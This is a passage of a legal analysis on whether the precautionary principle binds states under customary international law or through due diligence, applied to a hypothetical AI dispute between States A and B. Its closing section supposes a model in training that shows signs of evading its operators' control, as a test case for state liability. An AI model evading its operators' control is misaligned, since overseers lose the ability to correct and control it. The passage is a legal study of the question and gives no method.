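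Kelly's position helps B less than it first appears, because she also reads Principle 15 as allowing states to act under scientific uncertainty without requiring them to. If the custom has the same content, it only permits action, and A would not breach it by doing nothing. Kelly derives the duty from the Chamber's treatment of due diligence.

French welcomed the opinion overall and thought it reasonable, on balance, to include precaution in due diligence, since states had already accepted it elsewhere in the mining regime. But he warned that judges who push the law forward too quickly put themselves in a precarious position. He also argued that the phrase "plausible indications" undermines the remark about custom. If the Chamber's version of precaution differs from Principle 15, it is unclear which version is supposed to be turning into custom.

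Others wanted the Chamber to go further, mainly on liability. In its *Written Statement of the International Union for Conservation of Nature* (2010), IUCN asked the Chamber to treat precaution as a required measure, and in substance the Chamber did. IUCN also invited the Chamber to consider absolute liability for hazardous activities, and residual liability, under which the state pays for harm that nobody else covers. The Chamber declined because the Convention exempts a state from liability if it has taken the necessary and appropriate measures.

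Anton and colleagues, who had been IUCN's lawyers in the case, describe a "liability gap". If a company causes damage but neither it nor the state was at fault, there may be no one liable. Victims may also go unpaid if the company was at fault but is insolvent, or if the state was careless but its carelessness did not cause the harm. The Chamber suggested a trust fund to cover such damage. The gap would be much wider for AI, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

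### Applying the opinion to State A

B cannot rely on the mining regulations, because they apply to the seabed and A's company is training a model. B can cite the trend as evidence of where the law may be heading, but would have to show that the law has since got there. B's remaining option is to rely on paragraph 131.

A has a serious reply to it. The Chamber was interpreting a treaty obligation that states take on by choosing to sponsor a miner, whereas A has merely failed to stop a company from doing business. The Area also has an international authority and a special status as common heritage, and French cautions against drawing broad conclusions from such an unusual regime. A might not be a party to the Convention either. The United States, where several leading AI developers are based, has never ratified it, as Berman and colleagues note.

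B should concede that the Convention's duty does not bind A in this matter. But B can use the Chamber's account of due diligence. The Chamber took much of that account from outside the law of the sea, partly from *Pulp Mills* and partly from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities that may cause harm across borders. Neither source depends on sponsorship. On this view, Nauru had a duty because it decided to act as a sponsor, but what diligence involves comes from general law.

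B therefore needs another duty of due diligence that binds A, and the obvious candidate is the customary duty to prevent harm to other states. If that duty covers AI, the reasoning in paragraph 131 should apply to it as well, because a state that ignores plausible warnings fails to exercise due diligence whether the activity is at sea or on land. Relying on customary law may also help B complain before any harm has occurred. The Chamber noted in paragraph 178 that liability under the Convention requires damage, whereas under customary law a state may be liable for a breach that has caused no material damage.

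A's point about sponsorship is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2011. When the International Court of Justice agreed with paragraph 131 in its climate opinion, it was discussing greenhouse gases, which companies emit without state sponsorship.

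## Whether precaution meets the tests for customary law

If precaution were a customary rule in its own right, State B could argue, without relying on the law of seabed mining, that every state must take precautions against a serious but uncertain threat and that A has not done so. The seabed judges found only a trend towards such a rule, and on thin evidence. To show that the rule exists, B has to satisfy the tests that lawyers apply to any alleged custom.

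### What B would have to prove

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) require separate evidence of general practice and opinio juris. Evidence that many states regulate cautiously is therefore not enough to infer that they feel legally obliged to. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though not perfectly so, and the states most involved in the activity must have taken part in the practice. Opinio juris can be a sense of legal right as well as of legal obligation, so a custom may permit conduct without requiring it.

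The American government, at least, could not easily object to this method, because it called the text "an impressive draft" in comments recorded in the minutes of the International Law Commission.

The International Court of Justice set another requirement, for alleged customs that began in a treaty, in the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equally distant from the coasts. A 1958 convention prescribed that method where neighbours could not agree and no special circumstances justified another line. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, so its neighbours argued that equidistance had become custom.

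The court rejected this by eleven votes to six. It held that a treaty provision can become custom only if it is potentially of a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could form the basis of a general rule of law. It doubted that equidistance qualified, because the method was only a fallback if negotiations failed, there was no agreement on what "special circumstances" meant, and the convention let states opt out of the provision by reservation. The court then looked at some fifteen cases in which states had used equidistance. More than half of those states were parties to the convention or soon would be, so they may have been applying the convention rather than following a customary rule.

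Precaution does better than equidistance on the first and third points. It is not a fallback for failed negotiations, and several of the main treaties that contain it, including the UN climate convention, allow no reservations. The second point is a difficulty for B because states disagree about what counts as serious damage, how much evidence is enough and when a measure is cost-effective. But the court treated uncertainty about meaning as a ground for doubt and still went on to examine state practice, and it makes sense to do the same for precaution.

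### Sixty treaties and what they have in common

The 60 or so treaties that de Sadeleer counted do not prove a custom by themselves. The International Law Commission warns that this is true of repetition in treaties generally. The way states act when no treaty binds them would be better evidence, but it is much harder to find.

The 1992 climate convention has 198 parties, so it is a natural place to look for general acceptance of precaution. Its Article 3(3) closely follows Principle 15, but provides that the parties "should" take precautionary measures. In written comments to the International Court of Justice, the United States (2024) argued that only "shall" creates a binding obligation in this convention. If so, nearly every state has accepted precaution in a non-binding form. One reply is that the parties "shall be guided" by the principles in Article 3, which would at least require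 them to take precaution into account.

Treaties with firmer wording differ in what they require. Under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), states may not cite a lack of adequate scientific information to justify postponing conservation measures, a rule close to Principle 15. The 1996 London Protocol is much stricter and prohibits dumping at sea any waste that is not on a short approved list. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) allows a country to refuse a genetically modified organism despite scientific uncertainty, but does not require it to do so.

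The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar mixture in the *Asylum* case of 1950. Colombia had given a Peruvian politician refuge in its embassy in Lima, and claimed that Latin American custom allowed it to decide for itself whether his offence was political. The court found no such custom, partly because the region's states had made a rapid series of inconsistent conventions, which some had ratified and others had rejected. The record on precaution is less contradictory, since the treaties differ mostly in strength. But B cannot add the three kinds together and count all 60 treaties as support for the strongest.

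The Rio Declaration helps B somewhat more, because governments adopted it by consensus and Principle 15 is addressed to all states. On the Commission's approach, such a resolution can be evidence of custom, especially if it purports to declare existing law, but Principle 15 only sets out what states shall do from now on.

Regulatory practice is also mixed. In *The Reality of Precaution*, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues (2011) compared how the United States and Europe had regulated a sample of 100 risks since 1970, and found that neither was more cautious overall. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine particles in the air and the risk of mad cow disease from donated blood. This selective precaution is easier to explain if governments treat precaution as a policy option, to be used for the risks their voters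 care about, than if they believe the law requires it.

### Precaution in national courts

B can cite a national judgment as part of that state's practice and as possible evidence of what the state accepts as law. B can also cite it for its legal analysis, which may be persuasive.

Those who argue that precaution is customary law cite *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v Union of India* (1996) more than any other judgment. Tanneries in Tamil Nadu had been discharging untreated waste into the river Palar. India's Supreme Court held that sustainable development was part of customary international law and that precaution was one of its essential features. Indian law absorbs custom that does not conflict with it, so precaution was also part of Indian law. Under the court's formulation, authorities must anticipate and prevent environmental damage, they may not postpone measures because scientific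 certainty is lacking, and the developer must prove that its activity is harmless.

*Vellore* is good evidence of India's position but weaker evidence of what other states accept. The court did not survey their practice, and it conceded that jurists had yet to settle the main features of sustainable development. It also relied on the Indian constitution and domestic statutes. The facts did not call for precaution, since the pollution was already obvious. A survey before the court had found about 35,000 hectares of farmland partly or wholly unfit for cultivation. The third part of the formula, on the burden of proof, also goes well beyond Principle 15.

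Canada's Supreme Court was more tentative in *Spraytech v Hudson* (2001). The town of Hudson, Quebec, had restricted pesticide use, and two lawn-care companies argued that it had no power to do so. The majority upheld the by-law and noted a scholarly view that there might be enough state practice to support a good argument that precaution was customary law. Precaution supported the town's right to restrict pesticides, so the case is evidence for a permission to restrict.

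Of these three cases, only the English case of *Duddridge* (1994) raised the question that matters to B, which is whether precaution can compel a reluctant government to regulate an uncertain risk. Families in London feared that a new underground power cable would expose their children to electromagnetic fields and increase their risk of leukaemia. They asked the High Court to make the government regulate the fields as a precaution. The court refused because it regarded precaution as government policy, not a legal duty. The families relied mainly on European Community law rather than custom, so the judgment does not settle the international question.

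### What governments told the International Court of Justice

Governments seldom have to say publicly whether they think precaution binds them, but the climate proceedings gave them an occasion to do so. COSIS (2024), a commission of small island states that took part, reports that the court received 91 written statements. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that more than 100 countries and accredited organisations made submissions. The International Law Commission considers express public statements about what custom requires, including court pleadings, the clearest evidence of opinio juris.

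The United States opposed B's position on every point. In its first written statement, in March 2024, the United States (2024) argued that any climate obligations outside the climate treaties were "at most, quite general", and that states would satisfy them by carrying out those treaties. In its comments that August, it told the court that precaution is neither a rule of customary international law nor a general principle of law. It said the same of the polluter-pays principle and of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the idea that states' duties should vary with their contribution to a problem and their means.

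The United Kingdom also denied that precaution was custom. It argued that each treaty formulates such principles in its own way, so they have no fixed meaning outside that treaty. Its fallback argument, which could hurt B even if the first one failed, was that precaution contains no obligation to protect the climate. Even as custom, it said, precaution could at most help a court interpret obligations that come from somewhere else.

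Other governments disagreed. The United Kingdom listed fourteen states, among them Bangladesh, Brazil, France and Vanuatu, that appeared to treat at least one of four environmental principles as custom. It listed eight submissions on its own side, including those of Germany, Japan and the European Union. These lists don't show how many governments accept precaution as custom, because they cover all four principles together and a government could accept one while rejecting another. *State Positions Within the ICJ Advisory Proceedings* (2025), a review of the pleadings by the Russian research centre ICLRC, has headings for prevention and due diligence under customary law but none for precaution, which suggests that precaution was not the main point of dispute.

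The American and British denials count against B, even though they may be self-interested, since both countries have emitted a great deal of greenhouse gas. The International Law Commission gives extra weight to practice that goes against a state's interests, and a convenient denial deserves less credit as a sincere view of the law. But B requires evidence that states accept the rule, and a state that refuses out of self-interest has not accepted it. Custom requires broad acceptance with little or no objection, though not unanimity, and opinion in 2024 is hard to describe that way.

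In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice (2025) named the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to co-operate as the most directly relevant custom. It listed precaution separately, as a guiding principle for interpreting other rules. The court did not fully adopt either side's position on precaution, but its approach is close to the British fallback. It left open whether precaution might also be custom, but B can hardly cite the opinion as a finding that it is.

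### International judges before 2025

Individual judges have been more willing than courts to call precaution customary law. In 1995 France announced a new series of underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a 1974 case about earlier French tests, arguing that precaution required France to show in advance that the new tests would be safe. The court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three because the 1974 case had been about tests in the atmosphere, and it did not consider precaution.

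Two of the dissenters did consider precaution. Judge Weeramantry wrote that it was gaining support as part of international environmental law. He thought it addressed a problem of evidence, since the state that causes a danger often holds the information others need to prove it. Sir Geoffrey Palmer, the judge New Zealand appointed for the case, thought that precaution "may now be" a principle of custom relating to the environment. Both men worded their dissents cautiously. Weeramantry's point about evidence applies to AI, where the developer knows far more about its model than a foreign government does, but it is a reason for having a rule and does not show that states have accepted one.

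The *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999 were more promising for supporters of precaution because the judges acted on uncertain evidence. Australia and New Zealand complained that Japan was catching extra tuna under an experimental fishing programme, and they asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for interim protection. The parties' scientists disagreed about whether the stock was recovering. The tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the evidence, but it ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed catch limits and to act with "prudence and caution". It did not mention the precautionary principle.

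Judge Treves explained the tribunal's silence in a separate opinion. He understood why his colleagues were reluctant to say whether precaution was binding custom, and he thought they had no need to. Interim measures exist to keep matters as they are until another tribunal can decide the dispute. Waiting for scientific certainty would defeat that purpose, so caution is inherent in the procedure. On this explanation, the order reflects how courts protect a pending case, so it is weak evidence of what states owe each other outside litigation. Judge Laing, who was sympathetic to precaution, also said that the material before the tribunal did not allow it to decide whether precaution was custom. A year later, an arbitral tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the measures.

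In the *Kishenganga* arbitration, Pakistan objected to an Indian hydroelectric project that diverts water from a river the two countries share. In February 2013 the arbitrators read the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 in the light of customary environmental law, including the duty to prevent harm across borders. In their final award that December, they had to decide how much water India must leave in the river, although the data on the ecological effects were incomplete. They declined to adopt a precautionary approach because they thought it would make them policymakers and upset the balance of rights in the treaty. They set a minimum flow of nine cubic metres per second and allowed either state to seek a review seven years after the diversion began.

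In *Kishenganga*, the same arbitrators applied prevention as custom but refused to apply precaution. The governing treaty explains part of this contrast. It allowed them to use custom only as far as necessary to interpret or apply its terms, and it expressly entitled India to divert water. In the WTO hormones case, too, specific treaty terms left little room for precaution. A supporter of precaution might also have recommended the option of a later review in *Kishenganga*.

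None of these courts found that precaution was custom or ruled out that it could be. The question has come up repeatedly over some thirty years before the International Court of Justice, the law of the sea tribunal, the WTO's judges, and arbitrators, and each has decided its cases without answering it. Judges who thought the answer was clearly yes would probably have said so by now, since it would have made several of their decisions easier to justify.

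### The scholars' disagreement

*The Precautionary Principle as a Norm of Customary International Law* (Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale, 1997) argued that precaution had already become customary law, citing the many treaties, declarations and national policies that had adopted it within about a decade. The short period is no objection, because custom can form quickly. But this evidence consists largely of texts, which show that governments were willing to endorse precaution and leave open whether they thought themselves bound by it where they had signed nothing. A year later, WTO judges considering the same decade found general acceptance "less than clear".

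Philippe Sands and his co-authors are more guarded in their textbook *Principles of International Environmental Law*. They find enough state practice for a strong argument that precaution, as Principle 15 formulates it, reflects custom, but acknowledge that states have no clear and uniform understanding of what it means. This raises the question of how states can have accepted a rule whose meaning they do not share. Lawyers sometimes agree that a rule exists while disputing its exact content, a possibility the Commission's commentary recognises. That reasoning supports treating precaution as custom only if states' interpretations share a common core. Anyone relying on it has to identify that core and say whether it includes a duty.

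Arie Trouwborst has done the most to answer that question. In *The Precautionary Principle in General International Law* (2007), he accepts that precaution is custom and argues that it gives states both rights and duties. But he confines it to environmental protection, because that is where the practice comes from. Custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and they have not extended precaution further. There is a good argument that they should, since uncertainty is no better an excuse for ignoring a threat to people than for ignoring a threat to fish. For now, though, even Trouwborst's view, which suits B best on custom, would support a customary rule about AI only if B framed its complaint as one about environmental damage.

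Daniel Bodansky doubts that precaution is a rule of customary law. In *Scientific Uncertainty and the Precautionary Principle* (1991), he objected that it is too vague to serve as a regulatory standard because it does not specify how much caution to take. In *Customary (and Not So Customary) International Environmental Law* (1995), he argued that much of what passes for environmental custom reflects what states say to each other rather than how they regularly behave. Amador Hasbun notes that supporters value the flexibility that precaution's many definitions allow, though some scholars consider those definitions incompatible.

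Vagueness alone does not disqualify a norm. "Due diligence" and "significant harm" are also vague, yet courts apply both as law. The International Law Commission also accepts that customary law includes broad rules, which lawyers call principles. Bodansky's second argument, that states endorse precaution but regulate selectively, is harder to answer. If he is right, B has too little state practice behind it to qualify as custom.

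Other lawyers avoid the tests for custom by calling precaution a general principle. Patricia Birnie, Alan Boyle and Catherine Redgwell, in *International Law and the Environment* (2009), think courts can use it as one when they interpret and apply other rules. Judge Cançado Trindade, in his separate opinion in *Pulp Mills* (2010), criticised his colleagues for not recognising precaution as a general principle of environmental law. Druzin and colleagues published a similar argument about AI in 2025.

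This route has two drawbacks for B. A general principle still requires recognition by the community of nations, and the United States rejected the claim that precaution is either a general principle or customary law. And if the principle serves to guide how other rules are interpreted, as Birnie and her co-authors suggest, B still needs another rule that A has broken.

### Three versions, three answers

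Whether precaution is too vague to be customary law depends on which version states are said to have accepted, though the objection is usually made against the principle as a whole.

Agreement is widest on the weak version, which allows a government to restrict something before the evidence is conclusive. The Cartagena Protocol and *Spraytech* both support it, and even the United States conceded in the hormones case that the food-safety treaty leaves some room for precaution. States may agree that this permission exists while disputing how far it goes. But B needs a duty, and a state rarely needs custom to give it permission, since it is already free to regulate risky products in its own territory unless some other obligation prevents it.

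The strong version, which forbids an activity until its proponents prove it safe, has too little support to be custom. The London Protocol comes close to it for waste at sea, and the third part of the *Vellore* formula does so within India. The UN General Assembly endorsed something like it in the World Charter for Nature in 1982, by 111 votes to one with 18 abstentions. But the Charter is not a treaty, and state practice since then has not followed it. Governments routinely allow new chemicals, medicines and machines whose effects nobody fully understands. New Zealand's attempt to put the burden of proof on France failed in 1995, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*.

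The main dispute is about the moderate version, under which a state may not use uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring a serious threat. This version is less vague than Bodansky's criticism suggests, because it rules out only one reason for inaction, and a court can often tell whether a government relied on it. If A's officials wrote that they would not look into the danger until scientists had proved it, A would be in breach on any reading of Principle 15. The rule gives much less guidance if A had looked into the danger and decided that a light measure was enough.

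The moderate version is probably definite enough to be a customary rule, but B lacks proof that states have accepted it as one. The most widely ratified text uses "should", important industrial states deny any obligation, and no international court has confirmed one. On the present evidence, a court would more likely than not reject a freestanding customary duty of precaution, even for the environment. B's chances would be lower still for AI, because almost none of the state practice concerns it.

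This could change quite quickly. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf cases*, the court accepted that very widespread and representative participation in a convention might be enough to create a customary rule, even if little time had passed, provided it included the states whose interests were specially affected. For a rule about advanced AI, those would presumably include the few states that host the leading developers. A precautionary treaty would do little to create custom without them, however many other states joined.

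### Who could claim to be a persistent objector

Even if a court held that precaution had become custom, state A might not be bound if it had objected persistently while the rule was forming. An objection first made after the rule has formed is too late. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, the objection must be clear, other states must know of it, and the objector must maintain it without significant contradiction. The objector must also prove that it met these requirements.

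The United States has the best-documented claim. It cast the only vote against the World Charter for Nature. It told the WTO in the 1990s that precaution was an approach and not a customary rule, argued much the same in *EC–Biotech*, and repeated the point to the International Court of Justice in 2024. Amador Hasbun thinks American opposition may also explain why Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers to a precautionary "approach" in English, while official translations into other languages refer to a "principle".

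A government can accept precaution in a non-binding declaration, or by treaty for one activity, and still deny that custom imposes it everywhere. The United States joined the consensus at Rio and is a party to the Fish Stocks Agreement, which requires a precautionary approach to fisheries, but B could not use either fact to show a serious inconsistency in the US position.

A better argument for B is that the United States objected too late, though this depends on when the rule formed. If McIntyre and Mosedale were right that it had formed by 1997, the American statements in the hormones case came very late, and the United States would have to rely on what it said at Rio or before. If the rule formed only after 2011, those statements came well before it. B would therefore want to argue for an early date, but the evidence of custom is weakest for early dates.

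Most states have no comparable record. A government that had never taken a position on precaution could not claim the exception, but its silence would not prove that it had accepted the rule. Under the Commission's conclusions, silence counts as acceptance only if the state knew of the practice and the circumstances called for a response. Few governments have had to respond to another state's claim that they must take precautions against uncertain risks from AI.

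A successful objection exempts a state only from the rule to which it objected. The United States objects to precaution as a separate rule of custom, so its objection does not cancel the duty to prevent significant harm to other states. The International Law Commission also accepts that a lawyer may, with caution, deduce a more specific rule from a general one that states have already accepted. If B can show that careful prevention includes taking uncertain warnings seriously, objecting to the precautionary principle will not help A much.

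## Precaution as part of due diligence

Two international courts have held that due diligence includes taking uncertain warnings seriously, at least where the environment is at stake. ITLOS (2024) held this in an opinion on climate change and the law of the sea. The International Court of Justice followed in July 2025, drawing on a broader body of law but using more guarded language.

### The tribunal's opinion of May 2024

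A commission of small island states had asked the tribunal what the Law of the Sea Convention requires of states in response to climate change. The tribunal classified greenhouse gas emissions as marine pollution, which brought them under Article 194(1). That article obliges states to take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the sea. The tribunal discussed precaution twice when explaining how a state works out which measures are necessary.

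In paragraph 213, ITLOS held that states do not need scientific certainty to decide what is necessary, and that where certainty is lacking they "must apply the precautionary approach". The Convention never mentions precaution, but the judges found it implicit in the treaty's idea of pollution, which covers potential as well as actual harmful effects. This argument depends on the wording of one treaty, so State B could not use it in a complaint about an AI model.

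In the same paragraph, the tribunal quoted the 2011 remark about a trend towards custom, but it did not say whether the trend had produced a rule in the thirteen years since. It had little reason to, because it could already answer the question under the treaty.

Paragraph 242 is more useful to B because it relies on due diligence. The tribunal repeated the 2011 finding that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. It concluded that states would not meet their obligations under Article 194(1) if they "disregarded or did not adequately account for" the risks of activities under their control, even if the evidence of the risks' probability and severity was insufficient.

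The requirement to account adequately for a risk goes further than the 2011 opinion, which covered only states that disregard a risk. A government that commissions a two-page memo about a danger and then files it has not quite disregarded the danger, but it may not have adequately accounted for it. However, paragraph 242 omits the phrase "plausible indications", so it sets no minimum for the evidence.

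Precaution made little difference to the outcome. ITLOS found that the best available science already showed a high risk of severe harm, and it based its "stringent" standard of care on that finding. Its conclusion on Article 194(1), in paragraph 243, refers to the science, international standards and states' capabilities, but not to precaution.

### Paragraphs 293 and 294 of the 2025 opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about states' obligations under international law as a whole, so the court could consider custom that binds every state. The court started from the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and set out what due diligence involves under that duty. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, counts seven elements of due diligence in the opinion, and precaution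 is the fifth.

In paragraph 293, the court held that states are "required" to take appropriate measures where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm. Where the science is uncertain, they "should" not refrain from preventive action or delay it. The court then restated Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. A could argue that the change from "required" to "should" means precaution under uncertainty is not binding. The United States had argued in the same proceedings that "should" creates no binding obligation in the UN climate convention.

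Paragraph 294 makes that argument harder to sustain. The court agreed with the seabed judges that a state fails in its duty of due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". Such a failure is a breach, whichever verb the previous paragraph used. But the court concluded more mildly that precaution, "where applicable, guides States in the determination of the required standard of conduct" when they fulfil their customary duty to prevent significant harm.

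The International Court of Justice also widened the 2011 finding by quoting only part of it. The seabed judges had written about the due diligence "of sponsoring States". The court ended its quotation just before those words, as ITLOS had done in 2024, and applied the finding to the general duty to prevent environmental harm.

The court gave no reason for the extension, but the extension greatly weakens A's objection about sponsorship, at least for environmental harm.

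### What this settles

The binding rule is the duty to prevent. Precaution affects what a state must do to comply with that duty, and how soon.

The effect on timing is the clearer of the two. Under paragraph 294, A has to respond once there are plausible indications of a risk, whereas it could wait for the experts to agree if due diligence required action only on reliable evidence.

The court was less specific about how much care states must take when a risk is uncertain. In paragraph 283, it held that the standard is more demanding where generally recognised science shows that harm is highly probable. The standard is presumably less demanding for a merely plausible risk, other things being equal. Under the same paragraph, states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. Together, these passages suggest that a government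 that receives a plausible warning must first find out more, and that what it learns determines what it must do next.

B should therefore argue that A breached the duty to prevent, and cite precaution to explain why A's conduct fell short. B could still make this case if the court accepted the British argument that precaution can at most help a court interpret other obligations.

The drawback is that precaution extends only as far as the duty it helps to interpret, which the court described as a duty to prevent harm to the environment. If that duty does not cover the harm that B fears from AI, precaution cannot extend it.

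The duty is secure, at least within environmental law. In its climate opinion, the court relied partly on its statement of the duty in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Verfassungsblog points out that a split court adopted the 1996 opinion on its president's casting vote, whereas the climate opinion was unanimous. The 1996 split was over the legality of nuclear weapons, so it cast little doubt on the environmental duty, but a unanimous restatement still strengthens the duty.

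### Obligation or guidance

Commentators differ over how far paragraph 294 goes. On one reading, the court effectively made precaution obligatory. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, comes close to this reading in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). She calls it significant that the court accepted precaution as an integral part of due diligence, but does not discuss the sentence about guidance.

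Brunnée also reads the passage as applying only to threats of serious or irreversible harm, the threshold in Principle 15. If she is right, the 2025 opinion partly answers French's complaint that the seabed judges had lowered the threshold without explanation.

Paragraph 136 supports the stronger reading. In it, the International Court of Justice listed "appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures" among the elements of the conduct that due diligence requires. Including precaution in that list would be odd if it were only advice. Judge Charlesworth emphasised the role of precaution near the start of her separate opinion and related it to the obligation to assess environmental impacts. This link makes precaution more concrete, because a court can usually tell whether a government carried out an assessment.

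On the other reading, the court chose the words "where applicable" and "guides" to avoid declaring precaution a rule of custom. The best evidence is how it treated other norms in the same opinion. In paragraph 140, it reviewed the treaties, declarations and practice on co-operation to protect the environment, and called the duty to co-operate "a rule whose customary character has been established". In paragraph 160, it held that the polluter-pays principle was not part of the applicable law.

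Precaution received neither treatment. In paragraph 158, the court noted that many participants had addressed whether states must exercise precaution. It quoted Principle 15 and observed that states should also take such measures under the related climate treaties, but it did not say whether custom requires them to. It then grouped precaution with equity, sustainable development and "common but differentiated responsibilities" as guiding principles. It had just said that the last of these "does not establish new obligations". It did not say that about precaution, but the grouping gives little support to the view that precaution is an independent rule.

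Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, finds two customary duties in the ICJ's climate opinion, prevention and co-operation. He also lists more specific obligations that the court derived from prevention, such as regulating private operators and pursuing scientific information. Precaution does not appear on his list. Foster mentions precaution both as an element of due diligence and as a principle that guides interpretation, which seems the most accurate description of what the court did.

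A guiding principle can also be custom. In paragraph 142, the court held that the duty to co-operate is customary law and can also serve as a guide to interpreting other rules. So B can correctly say that the court did not deny that precaution is custom. A can answer that the judges evidently knew how to describe a norm as both custom and a guide, but described precaution only as a guide.

The court may have stayed silent because leaving a disputed point open made unanimity easier to reach. According to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*, this was only the fifth of the court's 29 advisory opinions to be unanimous, and judges who were not entirely satisfied with it wrote 12 separate opinions. The court seems to have done something similar with the right to a healthy environment. Foster reports that Judge Aurescu thought this right was custom and confirmed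 that the court had not explicitly said so. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes it less likely that the wording on precaution was accidental.

The phrase "where applicable" is also open to interpretation. The court probably meant that precaution applies where its usual conditions are met, namely a serious threat and scientific uncertainty. The words "if necessary" in paragraph 136 seem to serve the same purpose. One might argue instead that precaution applies only where a treaty or some other rule already makes it binding on the state concerned, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the court's previous sentence, which accepted that precaution is part of due diligence as such.

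On this interpretation, precaution mattered little in the climate case itself. In paragraph 137, the court described the risk to the climate system as "indisputably established". It therefore stated its view of uncertain risks while advising on a risk it regarded as certain. A state could reasonably ask a future court to reconsider paragraph 294 before applying it to a danger about which experts disagree.

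The second reading better describes the legal status of precaution, because the court avoided calling it custom, probably deliberately. The first better describes its practical effect, because a state that disregards plausible indications of environmental harm fails in its duty to prevent it, whether precaution is a rule or a guide. B should care more about the practical effect than the legal status.

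### The Institute and the Commission

About a month after the court's opinion, the Institute of International Law adopted a more explicit text, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). The Institute, often known by its French name, Institut de Droit International, is a private association of international lawyers. Its resolutions do not bind states, though courts may consult them as expert opinion.

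Article 3(4) of the resolution covers activities that "may entail a risk of serious or irreversible harm". For these, due diligence "encompasses the taking of appropriate precautionary measures". Article 6(3) requires states to share information and consult each other with a view to adopting such measures.

Article 5 of the resolution uses the phrase "plausible indications" more narrowly than the court's opinion does. If there are plausible indications that a proposed activity may cause significant harm, the state must ensure that somebody assesses the risk before the activity begins. The resolution ties this low evidential threshold to a duty to investigate, and reserves precautionary measures for risks of serious or irreversible harm. This is tidier than paragraph 294, which uses one phrase for both purposes. It would also suit A and B quite well, because A would know what a plausible warning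 requires of it and B would know what to look for.

B cannot rely on the resolution directly because it covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, not harm within B's own territory. The Institute of International Law presented the articles as obligations under general international law, but the preamble stresses the need for both "clarification and progressive development" of the rules. Lawyers use "progressive development" for proposals that go beyond existing law, and the text does not identify which articles those are. It also does not independently support Brunnée's reading of the court's opinion, because she was one of the resolution's two rapporteurs.

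The International Law Commission linked precaution to prevention well before either court did. In its commentary on the 2001 articles about hazardous activities, it accepted that preventing serious or irreversible damage may involve cautious measures even without full scientific certainty. More recently it has turned to due diligence itself. *Resilience of UNCLOS in the Context of the Ocean-Climate Nexus* (2025) cites an outline by Penelope Ridings, *Due Diligence in International Law*, in the Commission's 2024 report. Such an outline proposes a topic for study, so neither A nor B could cite it as the Commission's settled view on precaution.

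The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may soon have a chance to be clearer. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) reports that a request for a further climate opinion was pending there in August 2026. The request concerns obligations under the African Charter, so the court might address human rights more than customary law.

### A risk that never materialises

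The difference between a rule and a guide is easiest to see in a case where nothing goes wrong. Suppose researchers at A's company report signs that a model in training might evade its operators' control. Their evidence is plausible but inconclusive. A's officials read the report and ignore it. The company finishes training, uses the model for a year and retires it without incident. Assume also that the duty to prevent covers this kind of harm.

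A will say that it cannot have breached a duty to prevent harm when no harm occurred. Brunnée notes that some of the court's earlier judgments, including *Pulp Mills*, seemed to support this, because they appeared to treat a failure to take preventive steps as a breach only if harm had followed. She considers that a mistake, and the climate opinion corrects it. In paragraph 433, which she quotes, the court held that a failure to act can be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not".

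A's better reply is that there was never any risk. The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 274 that the duty to prevent arises only if there is a risk of significant harm, and added in paragraph 300 that the existence of a risk "should be determined objectively". Whether this reply succeeds depends on why no harm occurred.

The model may have been able to escape control and, by luck, did not. In that case, A disregarded a real risk and was in breach on either reading of paragraph 294.

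The question is harder if later research shows that a model of this type could never have done what the researchers feared. Under an independent rule of precaution, B would still have a straightforward case, because that rule concerns how a government treats uncertainty, and A treated it as a reason to do nothing. If precaution is only a guide, A can argue that it helps determine how much care a state owes once a risk has given rise to the duty, but cannot take the place of that risk.

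B probably has the stronger argument here too. An objective judgement need not rely on hindsight. Due diligence depends on what is reasonable in a state's circumstances, and A's included a credible warning that nobody had yet disproved. The phrase the court adopted also refers to *indications* of *potential* risks, and there can be indications of a risk that turns out not to exist. If a false alarm excused A afterwards, governments could ignore every warning and be in breach only when the danger proved real. Still, the climate opinion does not address the point, and a cautious court could side with A.

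The result is also less certain if A's officials did something, such as discussing the report for an afternoon and deciding that the company's existing safeguards were enough. They would not have disregarded the risk, so A might satisfy the test in paragraph 294 as the International Court of Justice worded it. Under the 2024 formula from ITLOS, a court would also ask whether that discussion adequately accounted for the danger. The 2024 formula is much better for B, but the tribunal was applying a treaty about the sea.

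How a court gathers evidence could also matter. Mayer interprets the climate opinion as hinting that courts could use a range of signs to judge whether a state is acting with due diligence overall. Repeated failures to take expected steps would create a rebuttable presumption against the state. This makes sense for greenhouse gases, which come from countless sources over many decades, but it fits AI less well. A government with a generally good record might ignore one warning about one model, and under this approach its record could count in its favour even though B's whole complaint is about that warning.

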